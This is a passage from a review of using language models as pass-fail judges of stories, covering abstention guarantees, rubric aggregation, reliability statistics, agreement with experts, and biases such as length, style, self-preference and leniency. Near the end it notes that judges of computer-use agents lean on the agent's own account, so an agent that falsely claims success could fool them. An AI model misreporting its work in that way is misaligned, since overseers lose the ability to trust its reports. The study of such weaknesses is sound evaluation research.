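*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a method for setting such limits with a guarantee. The user chooses a target, such as 90% agreement with the human majority, and the probability with which the judge must meet it. The method starts with only the judge's most confident verdicts and lowers the required confidence step by step. At each step, it uses a labelled sample to calculate an upper confidence bound on how often the judge disagrees with the human majority, and it stops before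 that bound exceeds 10%. The guarantee covers only the texts the judge decides, and it holds if new texts come from the same source as the labelled ones.

The judge's confidence has to predict human agreement well, or the method will leave too many cases undecided. Jung and colleagues found that ordinary token probabilities were overconfident. They instead showed the model examples of one person's preferences at a time, for up to five people, and averaged its answers. On one dataset, this reduced GPT-4 Turbo's average calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095. They also saved money by starting with a small model and using a stronger one only when the small model wasn't confident enough. If no model was confident enough, the case stayed undecided.

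One test of the method used pairs of summaries, with 500 labelled pairs and a target of 90% agreement that had to be met at least 90% of the time. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the method met the target 90.8% of the time and decided 55.7% of the pairs. GPT-4 Turbo with a fixed confidence limit of 0.9 decided 89.6% of the pairs but met the target only 42.0% of the time. These models are old, and a current judge might decide more cases. In a separate test on chatbot answers, people agreed with one another less on the undecided cases (0.815) than on the decided ones (0.902), so the method was leaving out cases that people also found hard.

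The guarantee has two gaps for someone judging single stories. First, Jung and colleagues tested it on comparisons between two texts, not on yes-no verdicts about one. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) does set a similar limit on errors for verdicts on whether a single answer is correct. Second, the guarantee covers passes and fails together, so if a judge decides 100 stories and gets 90 right, all ten errors could be false passes. An evaluator who is mainly worried about false passes should apply the test to the passed stories alone.

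### Combining several verdicts

An evaluator who asks several questions about each story needs a rule for turning the answers into one result. The rule might require a yes on every question, a yes on a set fraction of them, or a minimum average yes-score.

If a story must get a yes on every question to pass, even a small error rate per question can fail many good stories. Suppose a judge answers ten questions about a story that deserves ten yeses, with a 5% chance of wrongly answering no to each. If the errors are independent, its chance of passing is 0.95^10, or about 60%. More good stories pass if the errors overlap, up to 95% if they all fall on the same stories.

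Now suppose another story has one serious flaw, which only one of the ten questions covers, and the judge notices it 80% of the time. Allowing a single no helps the good story a great deal, but it helps the flawed one even more:

| Invented example, ten questions | Good story passes | Story with one serious flaw passes |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer must be yes | 60% | 13% |
| One no allowed | 91% | 69% |

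Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, found both effects in judges' verdicts on security reports about made-up computer systems. The researchers had planted the weaknesses themselves, so they knew which reports were correct. With one set of questions written by a model, only 5.6% of the correct reports got a yes on every question. Allowing one no raised this to 69.4%, while having the model reword the questions three times didn't raise it. Many of the questions demanded things the task had never asked for, such as advice on fixing the problem, so removing those demands was the better remedy.

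After one revision based on human-style pass-fail labels, a new set of questions passed 83.3% of the correct reports and caught all 72 flawed ones. But 24 of the flawed reports failed only one question, so allowing one "no" would have let a third of the flawed reports through. A lenient rule can compensate for bad questions, but when the questions are good, it passes flawed reports that a strict rule would catch.

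Every added question therefore needs to catch enough bad texts to justify the good ones it fails. Asgari and colleagues also tested this on answers that people had checked for made-up content. Going from three general questions to ten cut the share of sound answers that passed from 77.5% to 41.2%, but raised the share of faulty answers caught only from 92.5% to 95.0%. When the judge read the same ten questions as one paragraph and gave a single verdict, 75.0% of the sound answers passed.

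To find which questions wrongly fail good texts, Asgari and colleagues divide the blame for each such failure equally among the questions that got a no. For each question, they also count the bad texts that it alone caught. A question with a lot of blame and no such catches is a good candidate for removal. The evaluator has to repeat the count after each removal, because two questions may catch the same flaw, and removing both would let it through.

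Averaging the yes-scores keeps more information than counting yeses, but it lets strengths make up for a serious weakness. A story with nine scores of 0.95 and one of 0.10 averages 0.865, so it passes a mark of 0.8 even though it almost certainly fails one question. A story that scores 0.75 on all ten questions fails, although every answer would count as a yes with a cutoff of 0.5. *EverydayBench* guards against the first problem by also requiring a minimum score on each component. This requirement changed few results at its usual mark of 85%, but it is an easy way to protect against isolated failures.

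Adding questions can also make an average more accurate. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) shows mathematically that adding criteria to a weighted sum can keep reducing its errors, provided each criterion points in the same direction as human preferences and the criteria's errors are uncorrelated. If passing requires a yes to every question, however, even a useful question adds some false fails.

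The evaluator can give important questions more weight. *AsymmetryZero* (2026) does this by adding up the weights of the criteria a text meets and comparing the total with a pass mark. One reasonable argument for weighting is that judges are less reliable on subjective qualities such as tone than on format or length (*Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, 2026). But *From Structure to Validity* found no consistent improvement from weighting when the questions and answers stayed the same. Equal weights are a sensible start, with a separate requirement for any quality that a story must have.

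### Reliability figures that mislead about pass decisions

Some of the standard statistics for measuring a test's reliability in educational testing need no human labels, which makes them attractive for checking a judge. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, compared three of these statistics with the share of pass decisions that were correct.

Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions and wrote ten yes-no elements for each question, such as whether the answer mentioned a particular step in how a refrigerator works. Because Zhu had chosen which elements to include in each answer, the correct verdicts were known. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers, and in its 180 usable outputs, 4.72% of the verdicts were wrong. Nearly all the errors were yes verdicts for elements that were missing.

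One of the three statistics, KR-20, measures how consistently the ten elements separate good answers from poor ones. It was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts, so a perfect judge would have appeared about as unreliable by this measure. In simulations with the same error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality.

The other two take the pass mark into account. The dependability index depends on how far the scores are from the mark. Livingston–Lewis accuracy treats the ten elements as a sample from a larger set and estimates how often a text's result would match its result on the whole set. Neither measures how often the judge makes the right decision on the ten elements it was given:

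| Yeses needed to pass, of 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass decisions that were correct | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Dependability index, judge's verdicts | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Dependability index, correct verdicts | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Livingston–Lewis, judge's verdicts | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Livingston–Lewis, correct verdicts | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

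If these statistics measured the judge's accuracy, they would be 1 for the correct verdicts. An evaluator who relied on the dependability index might reject this judge at a pass mark of six, even though it gets 90% of the decisions right at that mark.

The study used only one judge, and the accuracy figures leave out the 30 unusable outputs. If each of those counts as a wrong decision, accuracy at a mark of five falls from 0.93 to 0.80. Zhu recommends reporting false passes and false fails separately for each element. This requires labels but lets the evaluator see what to fix. Five of the 130 elements accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors.

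## How well judges rate stories

The closest test of yes-no judging on fiction is *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023), which put the same fourteen questions about the same short stories to creative-writing experts and to the language models of the time. The experts agreed with one another moderately well, but the models hardly agreed with the experts at all. Those models are long out of date, though the design is still worth copying.

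### Experts and models on fourteen questions

The Torrance Test of Creative Writing consists of fourteen yes-no questions. It is named after an older psychological test of how people come up with ideas, but it measures only the finished story. Eight people who write, teach or study fiction proposed 126 ways to measure a story's creativity. The researchers sorted these into fourteen groups and chose one question for each. One question is whether the ending feels earned, and another is whether the story avoids clichés. A story's score is its number of yes answers, from 0 to 14.

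Twelve of the 48 stories came from *The New Yorker*. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote another twelve of similar length from one-sentence summaries of the same plots. Ten new experts, including university teachers, literary agents and writers with degrees in fiction, read the stories without knowing who had written them. For each story, three of the experts answered all fourteen questions. The *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7% of the questions, Claude's 30.0%, GPT-4's 27.9% and GPT-3.5's 8.7%.

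Kappa among the experts averaged 0.41 per question, but their total scores had a correlation of 0.69. Totals can agree better than single answers because disagreements cancel out. If two experts each fail a story on two questions, with no overlap, they agree on only 10 of the 14 questions but both give it a total of 12. Correlation also doesn't measure differences in strictness between experts.

The mix of stories probably also raised the correlation. The New Yorker stories averaged about 12 yeses and GPT-3.5's about 1, so experts who could tell only these groups apart would still have produced similar totals. Suppose the experts agreed only on the average level of each of the four groups, and their totals varied around those averages with a standard deviation of 2.7. By a rough calculation, the correlation would still be 0.69. The reported correlation therefore doesn't show that experts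 would agree on which of two GPT-4 stories was better, which is closer to what someone evaluating a single agent needs to know.

Chakrabarty and colleagues then asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 the questions, explaining each one and telling the models to reason before answering. They compared each model's answers with the majority answer of the three experts. Average kappa was 0.016 for GPT-3.5, 0.035 for GPT-4 and −0.006 for Claude, about what random answers would give. A majority is easier to match than one person, so if anything the comparison favoured the models.

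The models may have been able to tell the stories apart despite these low kappas. Several kappas on single questions were 0.00, which is also what a model gets by passing or failing every story. Such a model's yes-scores might still have ranked the stories sensibly, but the study compared only the verdicts.

Adding up the models' answers didn't help much either, since errors cancel out in a total only if the individual answers contain some information. *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used the totals to rank the three AI stories written from each plot, and compared the rankings with the experts'. The average rank correlation was 0.15 for Claude 1.3, −0.04 for GPT-4 and −0.40 for GPT-3.5.

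### Telling better stories from worse ones

Li and colleagues tried to improve the judge by having it compare each AI story with the New Yorker story that had the same plot. For each of the fourteen questions, the judge chose one of five answers, from "significantly better" to "significantly worse". It did this twice, with the stories in opposite orders. The AI story passed the question if, on average, it was rated no more than slightly worse than the published one.

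With Claude 3.5 as the judge, this method put 75% of the pairs of AI stories in the same order as the experts did, compared with 64% when the same model used the original questions. But twelve plots with three AI stories each make only 36 pairs, so the improvement is from 23 matching pairs to 27.

Li and colleagues also chose the passing rule on the same stories. They tried four cutoffs and kept the one that gave the best rank correlation, 0.49 for Claude 3.5. The other three gave between 0.20 and 0.37. Some of the advantage may therefore be luck.

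It is also unclear how much the published story contributed. When the researchers removed it and only asked for an analysis before the rating, Claude 3.5's rank correlation was still 0.45. On a second collection, with ten stories for each of five plots, GPT-4o ordered 78% of pairs correctly with or without the reference. A weaker model, Qwen2-72B, improved from 72% to 78% with the reference.

The method could still be useful, because comparing each story with a known one gives the judge a fixed standard. But that standard has to suit the stories. If every story is far worse than the reference, the judge fails them all and can't show which are better, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. They also tested only how the judge ranked the stories, not whether each one deserved to pass.

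A more recent study, *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026), compared a judge with ordinary readers on stories by people and newer models. It used 100 stories posted by people on a Reddit writing forum and 100 written by five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from prompts on the same forum. In total, 115 people rated stories from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities. The judge, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, rated the same qualities one at a time. Neither the people nor the judge was told who had written each story.

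| Average rating, 1 to 5 | Human stories, rated by people | AI stories, rated by people | Human stories, rated by judge | AI stories, rated by judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration (richness of detail) | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |

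People rated the two groups of stories similarly overall. Only the differences in elaboration and authenticity were statistically significant, and both favoured the AI stories. The judge rated the AI stories higher on all eleven qualities. On six of them, it gave every AI story a 5, so no pass mark for those qualities could separate good AI stories from poor ones.

The judge was favouring AI writing in general, since it was a Llama model and none of the five models that wrote the stories was. Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, but that term means a model's tendency to favour its own writing. The bias may be less of a problem when comparing two agents, since both benefit. It matters much more when comparing an agent with human writers, or when an evaluator sets the pass mark on human stories and then applies it to AI ones.

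The judge's ratings of the human stories varied more, so Tutone and colleagues could check whether it ranked those stories as readers did. Agreement, measured by Kendall's tau (a rank correlation), was highest for elaboration, at 0.31. It was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise.

These figures probably understate how well the judge predicts readers in general, because each story had an average of only 2.2 human ratings. If two readers' ratings typically correlated at 0.3, even a judge whose scores matched the average rating of all readers would correlate at only about 0.7 with the average of two. Language may have added more noise, because participants could read in English or Italian, 91% were native Italian speakers, and Gemini 3 Pro translated the human stories into Italian.

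The choice of judge also limits the result. Tutone and colleagues chose Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024, because others could reproduce the work at moderate cost. They note that other models might show a different degree of bias. They also used whole-number ratings. Averaging the five possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, as Haldar and colleagues did with news summaries, might have revealed some differences among the many stories rated 5.

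The two studies of human and AI stories also had different results on which are better. The experts in 2023 strongly preferred the human stories, while readers in 2026 found little difference. Newer models are one likely reason, but the readers were also different, and the human writers changed from published authors, including Haruki Murakami, to people posting on a forum. "As good as human writing" is therefore a usable pass mark only if the evaluator specifies which writers and which readers.

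### High agreement on easier questions

Some reports on story judges are much more favourable. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, trained models to write more varied stories and used a small open model, Gemma-3-12b-it, to check the results. On 100 stories, the judge agreed with human annotators 89.9% of the time, close to the 91.6% agreement among the annotators.

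That average covers seven questions, most of them easier than anything in the Torrance test:

| Question about the story | Agreement among people | Judge's agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Does it follow the prompt? | 92.3% | 90.4% |
| Is it free of remarks such as "Here is your story"? | 97.6% | 95.7% |
| Is it complete? | 100.0% | 94.1% |
| Is it coherent? | 97.0% | 92.7% |
| Which of nine genres is it? | 80.6% | 82.7% |
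| Is the tone humorous, somber or neutral? | 84.6% | 81.7% |
| Is it mainly description, action or dialogue? | 89.3% | 91.7% |

None of these questions is about whether the story is engaging or original. Three of them are about what kind of story it is, so no answer is better than another.

The coherence figure is the closest to the invented example's question about clarity, but it is weaker evidence of the judge's accuracy than it looks. For seven of the eight models in the study, the judge called at least 99.5% of the stories coherent, much like the invented judge that passes everything. If it also passed nearly all of the 100 annotated stories, 92.7% agreement could simply mean that people found about 93% of them coherent. Kappa or specificity would show whether the judge did better than passing everything, but Solati Dehkordi and Lampos report only raw agreement.

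The researchers also compared the judge with the annotators' combined answer but compared the annotators only with one another, which favours the judge. They say this could explain why the judge appears to do better than people on genre and style.

The judge is still useful for filtering out stories with obvious defects, such as stopping mid-sentence or opening with a remark to the user. A cheap model can remove many of these stories before anyone reads them. But the 89.9% is not evidence that the same judge can assess how good a story is.

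In *R²-Write*, a method for training models to revise their own drafts, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly separate faults that a judge can point to, such as repetition, factual errors and failure to do what the user asked, from matters of taste that have no right answer. Their method relies on a judge to find those faults. They report checking their scoring criteria against human judgement, which supports the choice of criteria but doesn't show how often the judge is right about a particular story.

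### Clarity, engagement and originality

Results for one quality of a story can't be assumed to hold for another. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026), a survey of how researchers use theories of narrative, recommends measuring individual features of stories instead of looking for one general benchmark of narrative quality. It also distinguishes the events of a story, the way it is told, and the situation in which someone reads it, and places readers' empathy in the third. Engagement belongs there too, because it depends on who is reading, while many obstacles to clarity are visible in the way a story is told.

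One might therefore expect experts to agree most about clarity, but in the Torrance test they didn't. These are five of the fourteen questions, with the AI figures averaged over the three models that wrote stories:

| Question about | New Yorker stories that passed | AI stories that passed | Kappa among experts | GPT-4's kappa with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 92% | 37% | 0.27 | −0.01 |
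| Ending | 92% | 20% | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Absence of clichés | 92% | 22% | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| A new idea for the reader | 75% | 10% | 0.66 | −0.01 |
| Meaning below the surface | 89% | 6% | 0.66 | 0.00 |

The coherence question was one of the two on which the experts agreed least. This may be partly because it asks whether the parts form a "unified, engaging, and satisfying whole", and a story can easily be unified without being engaging. The mix of stories may also have lowered agreement. Hardly any AI stories had meaning below the surface and most of the New Yorker stories did, so the question about subtext had few borderline cases. More than a third of the AI stories passed on coherence, which left more room for disagreement. The low kappa therefore doesn't show that clarity is more a matter of taste than originality.

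GPT-4's best result was on clichés, which a reader can point to on the page. It failed to predict whether a reader would come away with a new idea. This pattern is plausible, but testing three models on fourteen questions produced 42 kappas, and the highest could be partly due to chance.

The ratings that Tutone and colleagues collected suggest another reason why judges struggle with originality. People who rated a story as creative also tended to rate it as novel, original and surprising. The judge's creativity ratings were most closely related to its elaboration ratings and unrelated to its surprise ratings. A judge like this may reward rich description when asked about creativity. A narrower question, such as whether the plot takes a turn the reader wouldn't expect, makes the intended meaning clearer, although this judge also failed to predict which human stories people found surprising.

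The same study's results on engagement were mixed. The judge's ratings were weakly related to readers' ratings of a story's value, defined partly as being interesting or emotionally engaging. For effectiveness, which included whether the story entertained, the relation was too weak to rule out chance.

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *NARRA-GYM for Evaluating Interactive Narrative Agents*, found a difference between the text and the experience of reading it. In their test, a user describes a mood or a personal problem, and a model builds a story around it, which the user steers for about 20 minutes. Twelve people rated 80 of these sessions on seven qualities of the story and four of the experience, such as satisfaction and whether they would use the system again. Three models rated the same eleven qualities.

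People's ratings differed from the judges' mostly on the experience, which people rated higher. The differences on relevance and coherence were smaller and less consistent. People also rated surprise and complexity higher, perhaps because a twist feels stronger to someone whose choices led to it than to a judge who only reads the transcript afterwards.

That explanation doesn't apply to a finished short story, where the reader and the judge see the same text, so the gap on engagement could be smaller there. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because people rated whether they would use the system again on a three-point scale while the judges used a five-point scale, and this was the quality on which people were most consistently more generous than the judges. If the gap were only a difference in level, it would also matter less, because a lower pass mark can correct it.

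A judge can screen stories for obvious failures of clarity, such as contradictions or a missing ending, once a labelled sample shows that it catches them. Results on engagement and originality are weak enough that a judge's yes shouldn't replace readers' judgments unless that particular judge has done well on similar stories.

### Ranking writers and grading one story

A judge can rank agents correctly even when many of its verdicts are wrong. Suppose the invented judge, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.60, also reads 200 stories by a second invented agent, and humans would call 150 of them clear. The judge passes 135 of the clear stories and 20 of the unclear ones, for a pass rate of 77.5%, compared with 70% for the original agent. It correctly ranks the second agent higher, although 35 of its 200 verdicts on that agent's stories are wrong.

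This works only if the judge makes errors at similar rates for both agents. Suppose a third agent writes 120 clear stories out of 200, but in a polished style that makes the judge more likely to pass them. If the judge passes 108 of the clear stories and 56 of the 80 unclear ones, the third agent's pass rate is 82%, the highest of the three, even though it wrote no more clear stories than the original agent. The Llama judge's preference for AI stories over human ones may be an error of this kind.

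The results from real systems fit this picture. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos asked three people to rate the quality of sets of stories from three of their trained models. The average ratings were 4.02, 4.01 and 1.79 out of 5, and the automatic checks ranked the models in the same order. But the first two models were practically tied, and the third, according to the checks, finished fewer than 2% of its stories, a flaw almost any judge should be able to spot.

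Huang and colleagues compared nine models that were much closer in ability. The judges and people both put Claude Sonnet 4.6 first and Claude Opus 4.6 second, but disagreed about the middle of the ranking. For example, people placed Qwen3.5 and Doubao Seed 2.0 higher on story quality than the judges did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was one of the judges, though the other two judges also put a Claude model first.

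Neither the people's nor the judges' ranking of the middle models is very reliable. People gave 80 ratings, about nine per model, and each person rated sessions about their own experiences. The judges' ranking came from sessions with eight simulated users. Huang and colleagues conclude that judges are useful for a first screening but that people should check close calls.

The three judges also differed in how high they scored overall, as did the models Chiang and Lee tested. On the same 72 sessions, scored from 1 to 5, the average score was 1.97 from GPT-5.4-mini, 3.22 from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3.58 from Gemini 3.1 Pro. With a pass mark of 3, none of the nine storytelling models would pass on its average score from GPT-5.4-mini, where the highest was 2.68. The highest average from Gemini 3.1 Pro was 4.92. Averaging the three judges' scores makes the ranking less dependent on any one judge,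 but it doesn't show where to set a pass mark.

Grading one story is harder still, because errors can't average out across many stories. In the reference-story test, the best judge put three-quarters of the story pairs in the same order as the experts. At that rate, an editor who relied on it to choose between two submissions would pick the one experts liked less about a quarter of the time.

None of these studies compares the yes-no verdicts of a current frontier model with those of professional writers. The Torrance test study had suitable experts, but the models it used as judges were from 2023. Tutone and colleagues used stories by recent models, but an older judge and a mixed group of readers, few of them professional writers. Huang and colleagues used recent judges, but tested them on interactive stories with twelve participants. Models have improved so much since 2023 that the kappas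 near zero are a poor guide to what today's best judges can do. However, better results in other fields don't show how well today's models judge fiction.

An evaluator can repeat the experts' part of the test on new stories. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that one expert needs about half an hour, at a cost of about $20, to assess one story on all fourteen questions. At that rate, having three experts assess each of 100 stories would cost $6,000 and take 150 hours of their time. Trying a new judge on the original 48 stories is far cheaper, because the researchers released all 2,016 expert answers along with the experts' reasons. However, those answers have been public for years, so a recent model may have seen them in training, and a good result would need to be confirmed on new stories.

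## Checking for systematic errors

At a pass mark of 0.5, the invented judge wrongly passes 32 of the 80 unclear stories, but its specificity of 0.60 doesn't show which ones. A judge is biased when its errors depend on something the question doesn't ask about, such as a story's length or polish.

The best-known bias of model judges, a preference for whichever of two texts comes first, can't arise when the judge reads one story at a time. It has also become small when judges compare two texts. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models on pairs of identical answers and scored their preference for either position from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference. No model scored further than 0.04 from 0. But most measurements of other biases also come from comparisons, so they are only indirect evidence about a judge that reads one text at a time.

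### Length

A judge has a length bias if it gives longer texts more or less credit than readers do. Longer texts are often better, so a preference for them is only weak evidence of bias by itself. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), the judges preferred the longer summary in about 74% of the pairs in which they chose a winner. After the researchers made the writing models keep to a target word count, that share fell to about 57%. Some of the original preference may have been justified, because a longer summary has room for more facts.

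Soumik tested padding more directly, with 50 pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better. On the same scale from −1 to 1, the preference for the longer answer was 0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answer, at −0.12. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a new judge favours longer answers, and can't correct for a length bias without measuring it first.

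The evidence on single texts is mixed too. *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026) reports correlations of at most 0.15 between an answer's length and its score, and the answers with the top mark were shorter than those one mark below. A weak correlation doesn't rule out a bias, because if readers thought the longer answers were worse, a judge that gave long and short answers similar scores would still be favouring the long ones. The six judges that Maia Polo and colleagues studied gave longer responses less credit than people did.

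The test therefore needs human ratings. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on model ratings of language learners' requests, subtracts the human score from the judge's score for each text and checks whether the difference grows with text length. The tutorial's simulated data had a built-in length bias that its earlier checks of consistency and agreement did not detect.

With yes-no labels, an evaluator can compare the errors on shorter and longer stories. Suppose the 200 invented stories divide like this:

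| Invented example, pass mark 0.5 | 100 shorter stories | 100 longer stories |
|---|---|---|
| Clear stories passed, of 60 | 51 | 57 |
| Unclear stories passed, of 40 | 10 | 22 |
| Judge's pass rate | 61% | 79% |
| Human pass rate | 60% | 60% |

The overall specificity of 0.60 is the average of 0.75 for shorter stories and 0.45 for longer ones. The difference of 0.30 has a standard error of about 0.10, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

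### Polished style

Soumik also showed the models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, a simple code for headings, bullet points and bold type. The preference for markdown ranged from 0.40 to 0.76 for four of the models and was 0.10 for GPT-4o. Easier reading doesn't seem to explain the preference, because two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while those four models chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

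Stories rarely contain bullet points, so the effect of wording matters more here. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, measured it with judges that graded one answer at a time. They wrote good answers to 60 questions in maths, programming and essay writing, then made three altered versions of each. Two models graded every version from 1 to 10, with explicit instructions to ignore grammar, writing style and informal language. The essays still lost marks:

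| Average loss on essays, in points | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar mistakes | 0.60 | 0.30 |

In maths and programming, only one of the twelve losses was statistically significant. The judges followed the instruction much better when an answer was plainly right or wrong. However, both models are old, and each human score applied to a question as a whole rather than to each version separately. Readers might also have found some of the informal essays less well argued.

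Style can change verdicts as well as scores. *Style over Substance?* (2026) rewrote research papers in more confident language without changing the science. Model reviewers preferred the confident versions, and the rewriting often moved a paper across the acceptance threshold.

A preference for polished prose is a bias under some criteria but not others. Lively sentences can make a story more engaging, so a judge of engagement may be right to reward them. A judge of clarity, however, shouldn't pass a story for its graceful sentences if readers can't tell who is speaking. An evaluator can test for this error by polishing stories that humans call unclear, without fixing the confusion, and counting how many the judge now passes.

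### A model's own writing and familiar writing

A judge shows self-preference only if it gives text from its own model more credit than the text deserves. High scores alone don't prove this, since the model may write well.

The best evidence for yes-no judging comes from Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Twelve models judged one another's answers and their own, one criterion at a time. Some of the criteria, such as "no commas", were ones a program could check, so the researchers knew which verdicts were wrong. They calculated:

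self-preference ratio = false-pass rate on the judge's own texts / average false-pass rate on texts from unrelated models

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On instructions like the one about commas, eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but only two were clearly above it. On computer code, most judges had ratios clearly above 1, and GPT-5's was 20. A ratio that high is possible only if GPT-5 passed at most 5% of the other models' faulty code.

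On health conversations, where many criteria were subjective, the ratio was 1.54 for GPT-5 and 0.71 for Llama 4 Maverick, which was stricter with its own answers. GPT-5's bias raised its own score by about 4 points out of 100. These figures are less certain because the standard was a majority vote of five models. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication than on criteria about accuracy, so it may also be a problem when judging stories. But in a separate comparison of methods, it was much weaker when judges gave yes-no verdicts than when they chose between two texts.

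One proposed explanation is that a model may favour text it finds predictable, and it usually finds its own text predictable. If that were the full explanation, the ratio would fall to 1 among texts that are equally predictable to the judge. Among the most predictable quarter of texts, it was still 1.48 on code, though only 1.03 on health conversations. Recognition seemed to matter more on code. Pombal and colleagues asked nine of the models whether they had written each text. The ratio for the models' own code was 1.88 when they recognised it and 0.72 when they didn't.

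A judge can also favour other models from the same company. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes a way to check whether familiarity explains this preference. The method records the probability the judge assigns to each text's tokens, then measures how much of the preference remains after adjusting for that probability.

To test for self-preference without an answer key, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares the rank a judge gives its own model's answer with the ranks outside judges give the same answer. Because the answer is the same, its quality cancels out. With yes-scores, the evaluator also has to subtract the judge's general tendency to score higher than the outside judges. Suppose a judge gives its own model's stories an average of 0.80, while outside judges give them 0.70. For other models' stories, the averages are 0.72 and 0.68. The judge scores its own model's stories 0.10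 higher than the outside judges do and the other stories 0.04 higher, which leaves 0.06 as possible self-preference.

Problem difficulty can still distort such a comparison. A judge may pass its own wrong answer simply because the problem is too hard for it, so *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) uses wrong answers from an equally capable model as the baseline.

The evaluator should also remove author names. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a task in which models made selections instead of writing text, so that writing style couldn't reveal the author. Without labels, self-preference disappeared. With labels, judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another's, whether or not the labels were true.

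### Saying "no" too often and approving too much

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models share the human tendency to agree with survey questions, and reported that five models instead leaned towards "no" in English. Models that judge real work, however, usually approve too much of it. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because they measure different things, and Braun's counts also suggest a different reading of the lean towards "no".

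Braun asked about legal texts in several wordings. A neutral question offered two named options, such as "valid" and "void". Others asked "Is this clause valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" GPT-4o answered 3,394 English questions in each form:

| Wording | Answers accepting the statement | Answers rejecting the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Two named options | 2,129 | 1,265 |
| Yes-no question | 1,249 ("yes") | 2,145 ("no") |
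| "Do you disagree…?" | 1,476 ("no") | 1,918 ("yes") |

The yes-no question produced many more rejections than the neutral one, and all five models shifted in the same direction. Braun also reports more noes to the "disagree" question, but that result compares the 1,476 noes with the 1,265 rejections in the first row. A "no" to that question accepts the statement, so the noes should be compared with the 2,129 acceptances. By that comparison "no" became rarer, as it did for the other four models. The models seem to have leaned towards rejecting the statement, whether that took a "yes" or a "no". Part of the shift may also come from the neutral question, which always named the positive option first. Braun found no clear pattern in German and Polish.

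Comparing a judge's verdicts with human labels shows whether it approves too much. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges on 1,019 records of agents using computers, each labeled a success or failure by people. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one overall, and about two to one among the strongest judges. Failures made up 57% of the records, which gave the judges more chances to accept wrongly, but this explains only a small part of the imbalance. A few judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were too strict.

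The judges relied heavily on the agent's own account. Removing the text of its thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of the verdicts, while changing which screenshots the judges received altered only 5% to 7%. An agent that claimed success after failing could therefore mislead them.

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) at the National University of Singapore found even greater leniency in *Beyond Consensus*. They asked 14 models to check feedback that models had written on 366 faulty student programs. The checkers typically accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. The team's project page, AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, compares this to rubber-stamping. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a checker with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25 would be right about 91% of the time, compared with about 92.5% for one that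 accepted everything.

These judges had to find a fault before they could reject anything, so a judge that missed the fault would approve. Braun's models only had to classify a short passage, and the main result compares their answers under one wording with their answers under another, not with the correct answers. A model could easily show both patterns. A yes-no question might make its answers somewhat more negative than a neutral question would, while the model still misses most of the faults that people notice.

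A story doesn't include claims about its own clarity, so a judge of clarity won't face anything like the agent's misleading account. But it can still overlook a confusing scene in the middle of the story. A more detailed prompt may make the judge less lenient, as it did in the exam-marking study.

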